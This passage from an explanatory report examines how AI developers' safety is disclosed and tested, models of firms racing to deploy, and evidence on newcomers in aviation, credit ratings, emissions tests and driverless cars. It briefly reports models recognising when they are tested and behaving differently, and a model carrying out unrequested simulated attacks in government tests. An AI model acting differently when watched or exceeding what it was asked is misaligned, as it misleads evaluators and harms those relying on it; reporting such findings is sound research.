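| Outside audit | Whether a developer follows a rule or its own policy | An independent auditor | Only if the auditors use one standard |
| Certificate | Whether a firm's methods meet a standard | The certifying body | Only as pass or fail |
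| Insurance | The insurer's view of likely claims, through the premium | The insurer | In principle, but premiums are usually private |

System cards, the documents that developers publish with their models, contain the most detail about safety. But customers who can't test a model's resistance to misuse can't verify what its system card says about it, and even a careless developer can write a reassuring one. System cards therefore help most when an outsider has repeated some of the tests.

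The Foundation Model Transparency Index is the closest thing to a common measure. Its latest edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), covers thirteen companies. They scored an average of 40 out of 100, a significant fall from the year before, according to Stanford University's *Transparency in AI is on the decline* (2025). *Transparency in AI is on the Decline*, a longer account from the university's institute for human-centred AI (Stanford HAI), reports that xAI and the image company Midjourney each scored 14, among the lowest scores in the index's history. Neither disclosed anything about the risks of its models or what it did to reduce them.

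xAI is an entrant with plenty of money, so the cost of writing a report can hardly explain its low score. The index measures disclosure, so the score does not show that xAI's safeguards were weak (the AI Safety Index grades companies' safety practices). Stanford CRFM's *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers* lists seven companies that submitted their own reports and six, including xAI, Anthropic and DeepSeek, whose reports the index team had to write. The index assessed models from 2025, such as Grok 3 and Claude 4, which newer ones have since replaced.

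The four companies that sell mainly to businesses were far more open than the other nine, according to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index*. On questions about how they built their models, they earned around five times as many points on average. Business customers can send a supplier a list of questions and refuse to sign until they have answers, which a person downloading a chatbot can't do. With only four such companies, the difference could have other causes, but it suggests that an entrant selling to large businesses has more reason to document its precautions than one selling to the public.

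Outside testers could supply what developers leave out, but they were struggling in 2026. Some told Axios that they had days to study a model before its release, down from weeks. Several teams may have to share one connection with capped usage. Harder tests are also expensive. EquiStamp, a testing company, wanted to see whether models could exploit serious, unpublished software flaws, and found that information about a single flaw can cost $50,000 to $100,000.

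Many leading models now score so highly on routine security tests that the scores no longer separate them, and a researcher at Cisco suspects that some companies train on the test questions. Models are also getting better at recognising when they are being tested, so their behaviour in a test may not match their behaviour with customers. Unlike Los Angeles restaurants, which had to accept inspections, AI companies let testers in voluntarily. Lawrence Chan, formerly of the testing organisation METR, says this is why testers get short deadlines and limited access, since they have to "stay on their good side".

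Government institutes can run the same test on several models. In September 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute reported that an early version of GPT-6 Astra carried out an unrequested simulated attack in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol (The Next Web, *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests*, 2026). A customer could understand that comparison, but both models come from OpenAI. The institute also tested Astra with OpenAI's cyber filters switched off, so the figure is a better measure of the model's tendencies than of the safety of the product on sale.

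Audits may become more common. Illinois will require large developers to pay for one every year, and on 29 September 2026 Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a voluntary White House accord that covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee (Associated Press, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, 2026). These companies are all large or famous, so an audit under the accord would help customers compare them with one another but give no information about a small newcomer. Auditors may also be lenient. The inspectors in Los Angeles raised some scores from 89 to 90 even though restaurants were not paying them for a good grade.

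Certificates could do more for an unknown firm. If customers trusted a certificate enough to pay full price from the first day, the careful entrant in Shapiro's model would avoid its initial loss. But Creane and Jeitschko point out that many certifying bodies approve a firm's inputs or methods rather than the quality of what it sells; passing the bar exam, for example, doesn't guarantee good legal advice. A certificate for having a safety procedure would be of little use to customers if careless developers could get it as easily as careful ones.

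An insurer has more reason to look closely, because it loses money if it misjudges the risk. A low premium for a large amount of cover would therefore be a better signal to customers than the developer's own promise. But the premium would reflect only harm the developer might have to pay for, so customers would learn little from it about damage that nobody could trace to the model.

A developer can also offer a guarantee that compensates customers if something goes wrong. Shapiro leaves guarantees out of his model because they are imperfect, and gives the example of a washing machine that should last ten years but comes with a one-year guarantee. Also, if a start-up can't afford to compensate customers in full, its guarantee is worth no more than its assets.

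## How the advantage of deploying first changes every firm's margin

Customers who cannot compare the safety of two products have little reason to wait for the safer one. If they also tend to stay with the first product they try, a developer that spends six more months on testing may lose most of the market to faster competitors. This first-mover advantage, the extra market share gained by deploying first, gives both established developers and newcomers a reason to cut testing short. Economists have modelled the decision in several ways and disagree about whether more competitors make the outcome worse.

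### Deploying now or testing first

In *AI Safety and Competition*, Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026) model two identical firms that can each deploy a new AI technology in either of two periods. A safe product earns a monopolist 1 per period. An unsafe product causes a catastrophe as soon as a firm deploys it. The firm then withdraws the product and pays damages, which may be far smaller than the harm to society. A firm that waits in the first period can test its product privately. The test never flags a safe product but may miss an unsafe one.

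Many AI systems share methods and underlying models, so if one firm's product turns out to be unsafe, its rival's probably is too. A firm that deploys alone and whose product proves safe keeps more than half the market when its rival arrives. Choi and colleagues attribute this advantage to users' questions and corrections improving the product, the developer using its better model to build the next one, and customers finding it hard to leave a tool that has learned their habits. They acknowledge research suggesting that user data may help little where learning soon levels off.

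Suppose each product has a 20% chance of being unsafe, damages are 5, and both periods count equally. Testing is perfect, the risks are perfectly correlated, and the first mover keeps 80% of the market. Choi and colleagues do not give this example, but their formulas produce these expected profits:

- Both firms wait: 0.8 × ½ = 0.40 each
- One deploys alone: (0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 5) + 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.44
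- The other waits while its rival deploys: 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16
- Both deploy: ½ × (0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 5) + 0.8 × ½ = 0.30 each

A firm that expects its rival to wait earns more by deploying (0.44 against 0.40), and so does a firm that expects its rival to deploy (0.30 against 0.16). Both therefore deploy and earn 0.30 each, although each would have earned 0.40 if both had waited. The chance of a catastrophe rises from zero to 20%. This is a race to the bottom, in which each firm lowers its safety margin because of its rival.

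A firm that deploys early loses 0.2 on average in the first period, but it accepts the loss because its larger market share is worth 0.24 in the second. If the first mover kept only 70% of the market, the larger share would be worth 0.16, and neither firm would want to go first. But a firm that expected its rival to deploy would still do so, since it would earn 0.30 by deploying and 0.24 by waiting. Choi and colleagues call this a race driven by the fear of missing out. Both firms waiting and both firms deploying are stable outcomes, so a rumour that a rival is about to launch could lead both to deploy. If the first mover kept less than 62.5% of the market, both firms would wait whatever they expected of each other.

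The fear of missing out comes partly from how the model divides liability. Two firms that deploy together each serve half the market and pay half the damages, so the risk costs each firm less when its rival deploys too. If each had to pay the full damages of 5, a firm whose rival deployed would do better to wait.

Correlated risks make a race more likely. If the risks in the example were independent and the first mover kept 80%, a firm would earn slightly less by deploying alone than by waiting (0.472 against 0.480). With correlated risks, a firm with a safe product will probably face a rival whose product is also safe, so a head start is worth more. Choi and colleagues suggest that governments could support open-weight models to reduce the first-mover advantage, and could also encourage a wider variety of AI systems. These two aims may conflict, because firms that build on the same open-weight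 model share its flaws.

Higher damages would help, but the right amount for a single firm is too low for two competitors. Suppose a catastrophe causes total harm of 10, and a safe product is worth as much to customers as it earns the firm. By Choi and colleagues' formula, damages of 5 would then lead a monopolist to deploy at the best time for society. Two competing firms facing the same damages would both deploy too early, and damages would have to exceed 6.4 to ensure that both waited.

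### Waiting for a rival to go first

In the same model, firms can deploy early less often than would be best for them. This can happen when the risk is still 20% and damages are still 5, but the first mover keeps only 55% of the market and tests catch 85% of unsafe products.

| | Rival waits | Rival deploys |
|---|---|---|
| Firm waits | 0.26 | 0.36 |
| Firm deploys | 0.24 | 0.30 |

Waiting is now the better choice whatever the rival does. If the rival deploys, the firm learns whether its own product is safe without deploying it, and loses little of the market. Each firm hopes to learn from the other, so neither deploys in the first period, though both would have earned more if both had. Choi and colleagues call this insufficient entry, which is accurate only from the firms' point of view. The chance of a catastrophe is about 5.6% when both wait and 20% when both deploy, so people outside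 the market may prefer the delay.

Better testing makes waiting safer, but it also leaves a firm with less to learn from its rival's experience, so the danger of a race does not fall steadily as testing improves. When testing is perfect, a firm has no reason to watch what happens to anyone else, and only market share matters.

The model also gives a reason to expect latecomers to be more careful than pioneers. In the first example, a firm that deploys alone runs a 20% risk, while a rival that follows runs none, because it has tested its product and seen what happened to the pioneer's. AI entrants that arrive years after the established developers can study their rivals' failures too. This helps only if the failures become public and the products have similar flaws. Choi and colleagues also assume that the pioneer can withdraw an unsafe product, which matters because a developer cannot withdraw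 a model after publishing its weights.

### Whether more competitors mean more risk

Choi and colleagues compare two competing firms with two that coordinate, so their results don't show the effect of adding a third. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, vary the number of firms. The firms in their model race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that could match or exceed people at a wide range of mental work. Each firm divides its limited resources between speed, which improves its chance of being first, and safety, which lowers the chance of catastrophe. When more firms share the same total resources, more of the total goes to speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more likely to end in catastrophe.

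When more than a critical number of firms compete, they keep racing even though building AGI has a negative expected value for the winner. Dziuda explains in an article by the Harris School of Public Policy (2026), where she works, that a catastrophe would hurt a firm whether or not it had taken part, so it may as well try to win.

In a simple example, two firms compete for a prize of 100, and whoever wins has a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe that costs each firm 1,000. Winning is worth 0.9 × 100 − 0.1 × 1,000 = −10 on average. A firm that drops out lets its rival win and loses 100 on average, while one that stays in with an even chance of winning loses only 55 on average. Both firms therefore race, though both would be better off if neither did.

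The expected loss of 100 from the catastrophe is the same whether a firm stays or leaves, so it doesn't affect the decision. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) calls this the "cancellation effect", and uses the term "suicide region" for conditions in which firms deploy as fast as possible despite an expected loss. The paper argues that well-designed liability could still deter these firms, because the flaws that might end humanity could also cause lesser disasters. The cancellation is much weaker for more ordinary harms. For example, a company that stays out of the market for legal chatbots doesn't bear the loss when a rival's chatbot gives bad advice.

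Some kinds of entry make the race safer in Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' model. A cautious, publicly funded project can improve the outcome, partly because private firms respond by slowing down. A private firm that convincingly commits to caution can have a similar effect on its rivals. Giving each firm more resources always brings AGI closer, but it can also reduce the danger when there are few firms, because each can do more safety work as well as move faster.

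An earlier paper, Polborn's *Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (2025), reached a different conclusion about the number of competitors. In his model, each firm decides how far to loosen the restrictions on its technology. Looser restrictions make the product more powerful and win the firm more market share, but beyond some unknown point they cause a catastrophe for everyone. The chance of passing that point depends only on the firm with the loosest restrictions. Any stricter firm gives up market share without making the world safer, so it loosens its restrictions to match. All firms end up with the restrictions chosen by the firm most eager to win.

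Polborn works out a case in which the risk rises steadily as restrictions loosen. Let N be the number of firms, π the value of winning to the most eager firm as a fraction of what a catastrophe would cost it, and α the degree to which a stronger product wins a larger share. In the least risky equilibrium:

chance of catastrophe = 1 ÷ [ 1 + (N² ÷ (N − 1)) × (1 + π/N) ÷ (α × π) ]

If each firm fears a catastrophe ten times as much as it values winning (π = 0.1) and a technical lead is only modestly decisive (α = 3), the chance of catastrophe is 6.7% with two firms and 6.1% with three. A third firm makes it harder for any one of them to win by loosening its restrictions slightly, while a catastrophe remains just as bad. A developer without rivals would take no risk, because it would win anyway, so two firms are the worst case. If even a small technical lead were nearly decisive (α = 30), two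 firms with the same fear of catastrophe would accept a 42% chance of it.

These results hold only if the additional firm is no more reckless than the others. If the third firm values winning five times as much as its rivals do, so that π is 0.5, the chance of catastrophe rises to 22%, more than three times the chance with two firms. The established firms also loosen their restrictions to match the entrant's. Anyone who compared the three firms afterwards would find identical safety margins and might conclude that the newcomer was no worse than the others. They would see the entrant's effect only if they compared the established firms before and after it arrived.

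The two models differ mainly in what changes when another firm enters. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues hold the industry's total resources fixed and reward the first firm to reach AGI. In Polborn's model, being careful costs no money, and every firm ends up with a product to compete with. The fixed total is realistic if entrants must compete for the same scarce chips and researchers, but less so if they bring new money that expands the supply. Polborn's assumptions seem closer to a market in which several chatbots survive. But that model also always has a less hopeful equilibrium, in which every firm drops all its restrictions.

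### When safety makes a product cheaper to sell

Competition can also make firms spend more on safety. In Tsoy's model, businesses that use the same developer's AI model can take sales from one another by reducing accidents. The developer first decides how much safety training to do and then negotiates a fee with each business. The businesses add safety training of their own and compete for customers. Accidents raise their costs:

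cost per unit = a + b ÷ nˢ

Here a is the cost with a perfectly trained model, b is how expensive accidents are, n is the effective amount of safety training data, and s is how quickly more data reduces accidents.

Suppose two businesses sell similar products and each earns $45.9m before paying the developer. Either could spend $25m on enough safety training to cut its unit costs by a quarter. If substitutability is 0.8 and initial costs are 40% of the most any customer would pay, Tsoy's formulas for competition give the following profits.

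| | Rival does not invest | Rival invests |
|---|---|---|
| Business does not invest | $45.9m | $36.3m |
| Business invests | $50.0m | $37.5m |

Investing is the better choice in both columns, so both businesses invest and earn $37.5m each, less than if neither had invested. The incentives are the same as in Choi and colleagues' first example, but here they push firms towards more safety.

The developer may still invest too little because its fees capture only part of the benefit. Tsoy finds much the same when he makes the developer liable for accidents. In his model, minimum safety levels for either the developer or the businesses raise investment, whereas Laufer and colleagues found that a weak minimum can backfire. Tsoy attributes the difference to their model, which treats costs more simply and has no competing businesses. He adds that strict rules reduce profits and might slow adoption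 or drive the developer out of the market.

The model also suggests one disadvantage for newcomers, because data that a business collects for its own purposes improve safety more than the same amount of the developer's general data. An insurer with millions of past customer conversations has plenty of relevant examples, while a start-up has to buy or invent them. The start-up may therefore have more accidents even if it wants to be just as safe.

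Whether competition raises or lowers safety margins thus depends largely on who pays for accidents and how soon. Tsoy's result applies to mistakes that lose a business money and customers, such as a travel company's chatbot giving wrong advice about cancellations. It doesn't apply when a model helps a stranger commit fraud, unless the victim can make the business pay.

### Why the newcomer would be the less careful one

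Models with identical firms can explain why safety margins fall across an industry, but not why entrants would have weaker margins than established developers. Choi and colleagues acknowledge that real AI companies approach safety differently. To explain the gap, a model has to give entrants and established firms different starting positions, as Jagadeesan and colleagues do by assuming that the public holds the entrant to a looser standard.

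A difference in wealth has a similar effect in Choi and colleagues' first example. Suppose the established firm would have to pay damages of 7 after a catastrophe, while the entrant's assets limit it to paying 3. The entrant now expects to make money in the first period (0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2), so it deploys regardless of what its rival does. The established firm would earn 0.10 by following it and 0.16 by waiting, so it waits. The entrant earns 0.84 in total.

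In this version, the entrant has the weaker safety margin because it has less to lose. The first-mover advantage raises its expected profit from 0.60 to 0.84 but does not change its decision, because it would deploy early anyway. The assumption that an unknown firm would keep 80% of the market is also generous. Many of an established developer's customers might wait for that developer's version, and an entrant that expected them to wait would have less to gain from a head start.

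Entrants may also be technically behind established firms. The best-known model of a race between unequal competitors is in Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's *Racing to the precipice* (2016), and *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) applies it to firms. Each firm has a level of capability and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. Safety slows a firm down, so the firm with the highest capability minus safety wins. The chance of disaster is 1 minus the winner's safety level. How much safety a firm will give up to win depends partly on its enmity, or how much it minds losing to a rival.

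Suppose both firms know each other's capabilities, and the leader is ahead by 0.3. A safe win is worth 1 to a firm, a rival's safe win is worth 0.5, and a disaster is worth nothing. The leader will choose a safety level of 0.6, which means a 40% chance of disaster. To overtake it, the laggard would have to set its own safety level below 0.3, so winning would be worth less than 0.3 on average. Letting the leader win is worth 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3, so the laggard has no reason to overtake. If the leader chose a safety level of 0.8, the laggard could overtake with a level just under 0.5, which would be worth more than the 0.4 from losing.

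More generally, the leader's safety level is its lead divided by the enmity, up to a maximum of 1. When the enmity is 0.5, a lead of 0.1 leaves an 80% chance of disaster, while a lead of 0.5 or more removes the danger. A laggard close behind therefore weakens the leader's safety margin without deploying anything, much as the threat of a new lender does in Petriconi's model of banking. Although the laggard is willing to take more risk, the leader's deployment is what puts the public at risk.

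Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022) find in a preliminary draft, *Safety Not Guaranteed*, that a closer race can be safer. They model two rival states that gradually learn more about a dangerous technology. In each period, a state can wait, deploy the most powerful version it knows how to build, or deploy a weaker version it understands better. A state that has fully mastered the technology can deploy it without risk, so both have a reason to wait.

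A laggard's best version may be one that the leader already understands well. In one of the paper's examples, a laggard that deploys such a version has an 11% chance of causing a disaster. If it first caught up with the leader, it could deploy an equally powerful version with a 1% chance. A laggard waits if it has little chance of winning with its current version or if it could live with losing. One that is capable enough to win and desperate not to lose deploys without waiting, so the overall risk falls if it catches up.

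Making the technology safer can also tempt a laggard to deploy. In an example with fairly low enmity, the laggard can hold back if deploying the most powerful available version carries a risk above about 17%. Below that level, both states always deploy the most powerful version they have, so a small improvement in safety can increase the overall chance of disaster.

Catching up with a rival doesn't guarantee restraint either. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) models two firms that choose how fast to develop AI while safety research advances at its own steady pace. When the firms are level, both pause if their technology is only a little ahead of what safety research can handle, but both race if it is far ahead. One likely reason is that a pause long enough to restore safety would delay profits for a long time, while the paper assumes that each further step beyond the safe level adds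 no more danger than the last, and possibly less.

Stafford and colleagues' distinction between laggards is useful for judging AI entrants, although companies differ from states. For the owners of a start-up that will close if its only product fails, losing the race may be almost as bad as causing a disaster, because limited liability caps their loss at what they invested in either case. If the start-up's model is also nearly as good as the leaders', it fits the description of the dangerous laggard. A large company entering from another industry can survive losing the race because it still has its original business. It therefore has less reason to gamble, unless its managers believe AI will eventually destroy that business too.

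Many entrants are too far behind to win any race for the most advanced model, so under this theory they have little reason to take extra risks. They may still cut their safety margins to win customers in a smaller market, such as companionship or legal advice, where a model doesn't have to be the best. The direct evidence that falling behind makes people reckless is also weak, since Fernández Domingos and Han's laboratory race produced only a suggestive result.

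## What entrants did in aviation, credit ratings, emissions testing and driverless cars

Researchers can compare newcomers with established firms in aviation, credit ratings, emissions testing and driverless cars because all four markets have public records of accidents or standards. The markets differ in what customers want. An airline passenger wants a safe flight, while the owner of an old car wants it to pass its emissions test.

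### Airlines after deregulation

In 1978 the US government began to give up control over airlines' routes and fares. It kept the safety rules, and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) continued to enforce them for both new and established airlines. Looser rules for newcomers therefore cannot explain any difference in safety between the two groups.

Barnett and Higgins (1989), in *Airline Safety*, estimated a passenger's chance of dying on a flight, counting a crash that killed half the passengers as half a crash. For 1979 to 1986, they put the risk at 1 in 11.8 million on established airlines and 1 in 870,000 on 19 new jet airlines, according to Rose (1991), in *Fear of Flying?*, a review of research on airline safety. The difference was statistically significant, but only three of the 19 entrants had any passenger deaths, each in a single crash. If the three crashes were equally deadly,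 one fewer would have lowered the entrants' risk to about 1 in 1.3 million, still nine times that of the established airlines, and two fewer would have lowered it to between four and five times.

According to Savage (1999), in *Aviation Deregulation and Safety in the United States*, Kanafani and Keeler (1989) compared 25 entrants with 20 established airlines between 1982 and 1985 and could not show that the entrants were less safe. They looked at maintenance spending, FAA inspection results, near collisions in the air and accidents. They found weak evidence that entrants spent relatively more on maintenance and had fewer near collisions. The entrants' accident rate was higher on average, but McKenzie (1991), in *Making Sense of the Airline Safety Debate*, notes that the difference was not statistically significant.

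The way studies classify airlines makes these results harder to interpret. Kanafani and Keeler treated Southwest as an entrant and Pacific Southwest as an established airline, although both had previously flown within a single state. They also counted Braniff and Continental as entrants because both had recently emerged from bankruptcy. Other studies count World Airways, which Rose calls World Airlines, as an entrant. It was new to scheduled flights between states but had flown charters for years. Its two accidents gave it a rate of 51 per million departures in the early 1980s, and a single airline with a rate that high can change the average for a group of small airlines.

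The studies disagree largely because they count different accidents. The official definition of an accident covers everything from a crash with no survivors to a passenger's broken bone. Studies of all accidents mostly find no significant difference between new and established airlines, and Evans (1989) estimated that entrants had fewer than half as many accidents as comparable established airlines. He suggested that regulators may have watched entrants more closely. Studies of fatal accidents are much less favourable to entrants. Oster and Zorn (1989) found 0.90 fatal accidents per million departures among newer jet airlines, compared with 0.22 among established ones, but no significant difference on five other measures, including passenger deaths.

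Fatal accidents are rare, which makes their rates unstable, but they are hard to hide. Higgins (1987), in *Airline Safety*, a master's thesis that Barnett supervised, preferred to use fatal accidents because an airline might not report every minor one. Oster and Zorn also found that pilot error caused 0.60 accidents per million departures among entrants and 0.16 among the largest established airlines. That would fit a lack of experience, and Rose reports that airlines with more flying experience had fewer fatal accidents and fewer lesser incidents.

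### The government's comparison in 1996

*Aviation Safety* (1996), a report by the General Accounting Office, which audited federal agencies for Congress, covered a second wave of new airlines. It included 79 airlines in their first five years and 203 older ones. Between 1990 and 1994, the new airlines had 0.60 accidents per 100,000 departures, compared with 0.36 for the established airlines.

That comparison is misleading because most of the new airlines' flights were on small commuter planes, which had a higher accident rate than large planes among established airlines. Separating the two kinds of airline makes the comparison clearer. "Incidents" in the table are events short of an accident that could affect safety, such as engine failures.

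| Per 100,000 departures, 1990–94 | New large airlines | Established large airlines | New commuter airlines | Established commuter airlines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accidents | 1.35 | 0.30 | 0.48 | 0.46 |
| Incidents | 11.5 | 5.1 | 7.6 | 5.8 |
| FAA enforcement actions | 64.3 | 7.8 | 7.0 | 6.2 |

The newcomers had 13 accidents, compared with the nine to ten expected at the established airlines' rates for each type of plane. Chance alone would produce 13 or more about one time in six. Nearly all of the difference came from new large airlines. Their rate implies four accidents, compared with about one at the established rate, and chance would produce a gap that large less than 2% of the time.

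The eightfold gap in enforcement actions exaggerates the difference in conduct. FAA staff inspected new large airlines once every 20 departures and established ones once every 66, so they had more opportunities to find violations at the new airlines. Per 100 inspections, new large airlines had about 1.3 enforcement actions and established ones had 0.5, so the newcomers still look worse by a factor of about two and a half.

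The new airlines also varied widely, which the averages don't show. More than half had no incidents, and ten of the 29 new large airlines accounted for three quarters of that group's enforcement actions. GAO therefore warned against concluding that new airlines were unsafe. A rule that treated every entrant as dangerous would have burdened many with no recorded problems.

In their first year, new commuter airlines had about the same incident rate as established ones. By their third year they had twice that rate, after which it fell. At new large airlines, the rate more than tripled between the first year and the second. This pattern suggests that inexperience wasn't the only cause, since inexperience alone should have made the first year the worst. FAA officials suggested that fleets had grown faster than the airlines could train staff and maintain planes. That explanation is close to the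 claim that entrants accept thinner safety margins to win customers, although an airline can expand too quickly without deciding to cut maintenance.

Savage found a similar but mixed pattern for 1991 to 1995. New jet airlines had 50% more accidents and incidents per departure than established ones and 70% more near collisions, but 40% fewer recorded pilot errors, such as straying from an assigned altitude. He estimated that entrants' poorer record led to only 1.3 additional deaths a year, because they flew so few of the country's flights. Oster (2012) also concluded that the entrants' effect was not large, though it was hard to measure from such small numbers.

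Savage estimated that deregulation as a whole caused between 9 and 12 additional deaths a year in aviation but saved 200 to 300 lives, because people who would otherwise have driven took the cheaper and more frequent flights. An entrant with a thinner safety margin than its rivals can still save lives if its customers would otherwise have done something more dangerous.

### ValuJet

ValuJet, a low-fare airline, grew rapidly under weak oversight. It started in October 1993 with two planes and had 47 about two years later. An FAA inspection in October 1994 found 35 violations. The two most serious, flying a plane with broken cargo door locks and making more than 140 flights with a leaking hydraulic line, led to a fine of $8,500. A second detailed inspection in September 1995 found 58 violations. According to GAO, ValuJet's incident rate through the end of 1994 was 40% above the average for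 new large airlines, yet the FAA had inspected it only about a third as often as the others.

The FAA began a special review of ValuJet in February 1996, and a preliminary report on 6 May listed 130 findings. Five days later, one of the airline's planes crashed near Miami, killing all 110 people on board. ValuJet agreed in June to stop flying and resumed flights at the end of September with a much smaller fleet.

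Responsibility for the crash extended beyond ValuJet. Workers had illegally loaded oxygen generators as cargo, which caused an intense fire. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates US transport accidents, criticised ValuJet for failing to supervise its maintenance contractor, SabreTech, and SabreTech for failing to prepare and identify the generators properly, Ramon Lopez reported for FlightGlobal. The board criticised the FAA most harshly, according to the Los Angeles Times (1997). The FAA had not acted on the board's 1988 recommendation to require smoke detectors or fire extinguishers in cargo holds like the one where the fire started. The board concluded that this equipment would probably have prevented the crash.

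An established airline flying the same type of plane would have had the same unprotected cargo hold. ValuJet's particular weakness was relying on a contractor without checking its work. Many AI start-ups likewise depend on safeguards in another developer's model, and a small, fast-growing firm may have nobody free to test those safeguards.

### Profits, and what passengers could tell

If newcomers cut their safety margins because they lack money, established airlines in financial trouble should do the same. Rose's 1990 analysis of 35 US airlines from 1957 to 1986 found that a five-percentage-point increase in operating margin (operating profit as a share of revenue) was associated with about 5% fewer accidents and more than 15% fewer fatal accidents the following year. The link appeared strongest at small and medium-sized airlines and may not have existed at the largest.

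This result supports the idea that firms with less money take less care, but three quarters of the data came from before deregulation. Savage suggests it might reflect richer airlines buying safer jets sooner in the 1960s and 1970s. Most entrants after 1978 were small, so if the link held for them too, some of their extra risk may have come from thin profits, and any struggling airline of that size would have had it.

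Passengers had little chance of avoiding the riskier airlines. FlightGlobal reported that three days after the ValuJet crash, the head of the FAA told a Senate committee that low-cost airlines were no less safe than the major ones, and that "there is no grey area". But an FAA report completed nine days before the crash had found that low-cost airlines, excluding Southwest, had a far higher accident rate than the major ones. According to Time's *Does Air Safety Have a Price?*, the findings first appeared in a newspaper after the crash. GAO recommended that the government look into publishing safety measures for each airline. The FAA put some data online in 1997, but according to GAO, it never developed airline-specific measures that travellers could use.

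Customers returned soon after even a fatal crash. Borenstein and Zimmerman (1988) studied 13 fatal accidents between 1978 and 1985 and found that the airline lost a total of 10 to 15% of one month's traffic over the next four months. The estimate was barely significant, and most of the effect was over within two months. In the first two weeks after a DC-10 crashed in Iowa in 1989, one in three passengers who would normally have booked a DC-10 chose another plane, but eight weeks after the crash bookings were within 10% of their earlier level. A new airline could therefore expect passengers to notice its fares much more than its safety margin. However, passengers did not want a thinner margin, and the airline could not advertise one.

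### Credit ratings

A rating agency can win business by being lenient. A company or bank that sells bonds usually pays an agency to grade how likely the bonds are to be repaid, and a better grade lets the seller borrow more cheaply. The seller therefore wants a lenient rating, provided investors still trust it. Investors lose money if the grade is too generous, but they do not choose the agency.

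Moody's and Standard & Poor's dominated the market for corporate ratings until Fitch expanded in the late 1990s and early 2000s, partly through mergers. Fitch's market share grew faster in some industries than in others. *How Did Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?* (Becker and Milbourn, 2011) used these differences to study how the two established agencies responded. As Fitch's share of an industry rose, the established agencies' ratings became higher, less closely related to the interest rates investors demanded, and worse at predicting default. The weaker link with interest rates suggests that investors were using information that the ratings missed.

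That study is evidence of how entry affects established firms, and it doesn't show that Fitch itself was more lenient. The result is also disputed, because Fitch may have grown fastest in industries whose ratings were rising for other reasons. *Does Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?* (Bae, Kang and Wang, 2015) found no relationship between Fitch's market share and ratings after accounting for unobserved differences between industries.

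Flynn and Ghent (2018), in *Competition and Credit Ratings after the Fall*, studied newer agencies, such as Kroll and Morningstar, that began rating bonds backed by commercial mortgages after the financial crisis. These entrants gave higher ratings than the established agencies, especially to securities that pay only interest. They did so even though investors might have welcomed a strict newcomer, since the established agencies had a very poor reputation after many mortgage bonds they had given top grades collapsed. The established agencies also became more generous as the entrants gained market share.

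Published ratings can rise even when no agency has lowered its standards. Suppose each agency is equally likely to grade a bond one step too high, correctly or one step too low. With one agency, the average error is zero. If the seller asks two agencies and publishes only the better grade, the average published rating is 0.44 steps too high, and with three it is 0.67 steps too high. *Ratings Shopping and Asset Complexity* (Skreta and Veldkamp, 2009) shows how this can inflate ratings even when every agency is honest. A seller also has most reason to hire a new agency when that agency happens to be generous, which could explain part of the difference Flynn and Ghent found.

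This process resembles the winner's curse in banking, except that the rating agency still collects its fee and investors bear the loss.

The market for insurers' ratings produced the opposite result. A.M. Best had been the main agency rating US insurance companies before Standard & Poor's entered. *Information Effect of Entry into Credit Ratings Market* (Doherty, Kartasheva and Phillips, 2012) found that S&P required an insurer to be stronger than A.M. Best did for an equivalent rating. S&P's customers were mostly insurers that were better than average for their A.M. Best grade. They wanted a strict second opinion because it set them apart from weaker companies with the same grade.

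An entrant can win customers with a higher standard if the best customers benefit from proving their quality and the people they want to convince trust the test. Standard & Poor's already had a strong reputation from rating bonds, which an unknown start-up would lack. The entrants that Flynn and Ghent studied rated securities whose sellers had more to gain from a generous grade.

### Vehicle emissions tests

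In many places, car owners must have their cars' exhaust tested at a private garage. Owners whose cars fail must pay for repairs, while everyone benefits from the cleaner air, so few owners look for the strictest garage.

*Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett, Pierce, Snyder and Toffel, 2013) analysed 28 million emissions tests from more than 11,000 garages in New York State. It found that garages with more nearby competitors had higher pass rates, after allowing for differences between the cars, and were more likely to lose a customer whose car they failed. The state capped what garages could charge for a test, which limited price competition and left leniency as one of the few other ways to attract customers.

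The study also looked at new garages and concluded that firms use illegal leniency to enter the market, at least where prices are restricted. Of the evidence from the four markets, this most directly supports the claim that entrants lower standards to gain customers. New and established garages faced the same law and did the same routine test, so different rules or a lack of advanced skills are unlikely to explain the leniency.

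The researchers did not see anyone falsify a test, so they had to infer leniency from pass rates. Differences between customers could affect these rates, but they would probably make lenient garages look stricter than they were. A garage known for leniency would attract dirtier cars, which should fail more often under an honest test.

Customers can tell a lenient garage from a strict one because they find out within minutes whether their car has passed the emissions test. Hubbard (2002), in *How Do Consumers Motivate Experts?*, found that car owners in California were 30% more likely to return to a garage that had passed their car than to one that had failed it. Demand also depended on how often a garage failed other people's cars, so reputation mattered here too, but it rewarded the garages that car owners liked, whether or not their tests protected the public.

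### Driverless cars

Driverless cars are the only one of the four markets where the product is an AI system. Waymo, which began as a Google project in 2009, is the established developer. Uber, Cruise and Tesla entered later. Uber already had a large ride-hailing business, General Motors owned most of Cruise, and Tesla was a leading carmaker, so none was a small firm short of money.

In March 2018 an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The NTSB found that the car's sensors had detected her 5.6 seconds before the collision, but that the software kept changing its classification of her and did not predict her path correctly. Uber had programmed a one-second delay before emergency braking to avoid reacting to false alarms, and had disabled the car's original automatic braking whenever its own system was driving. The operator, who was supposed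 to step in, was watching a video on her phone. Uber had cut the number of operators in each car from two to one a few months earlier.

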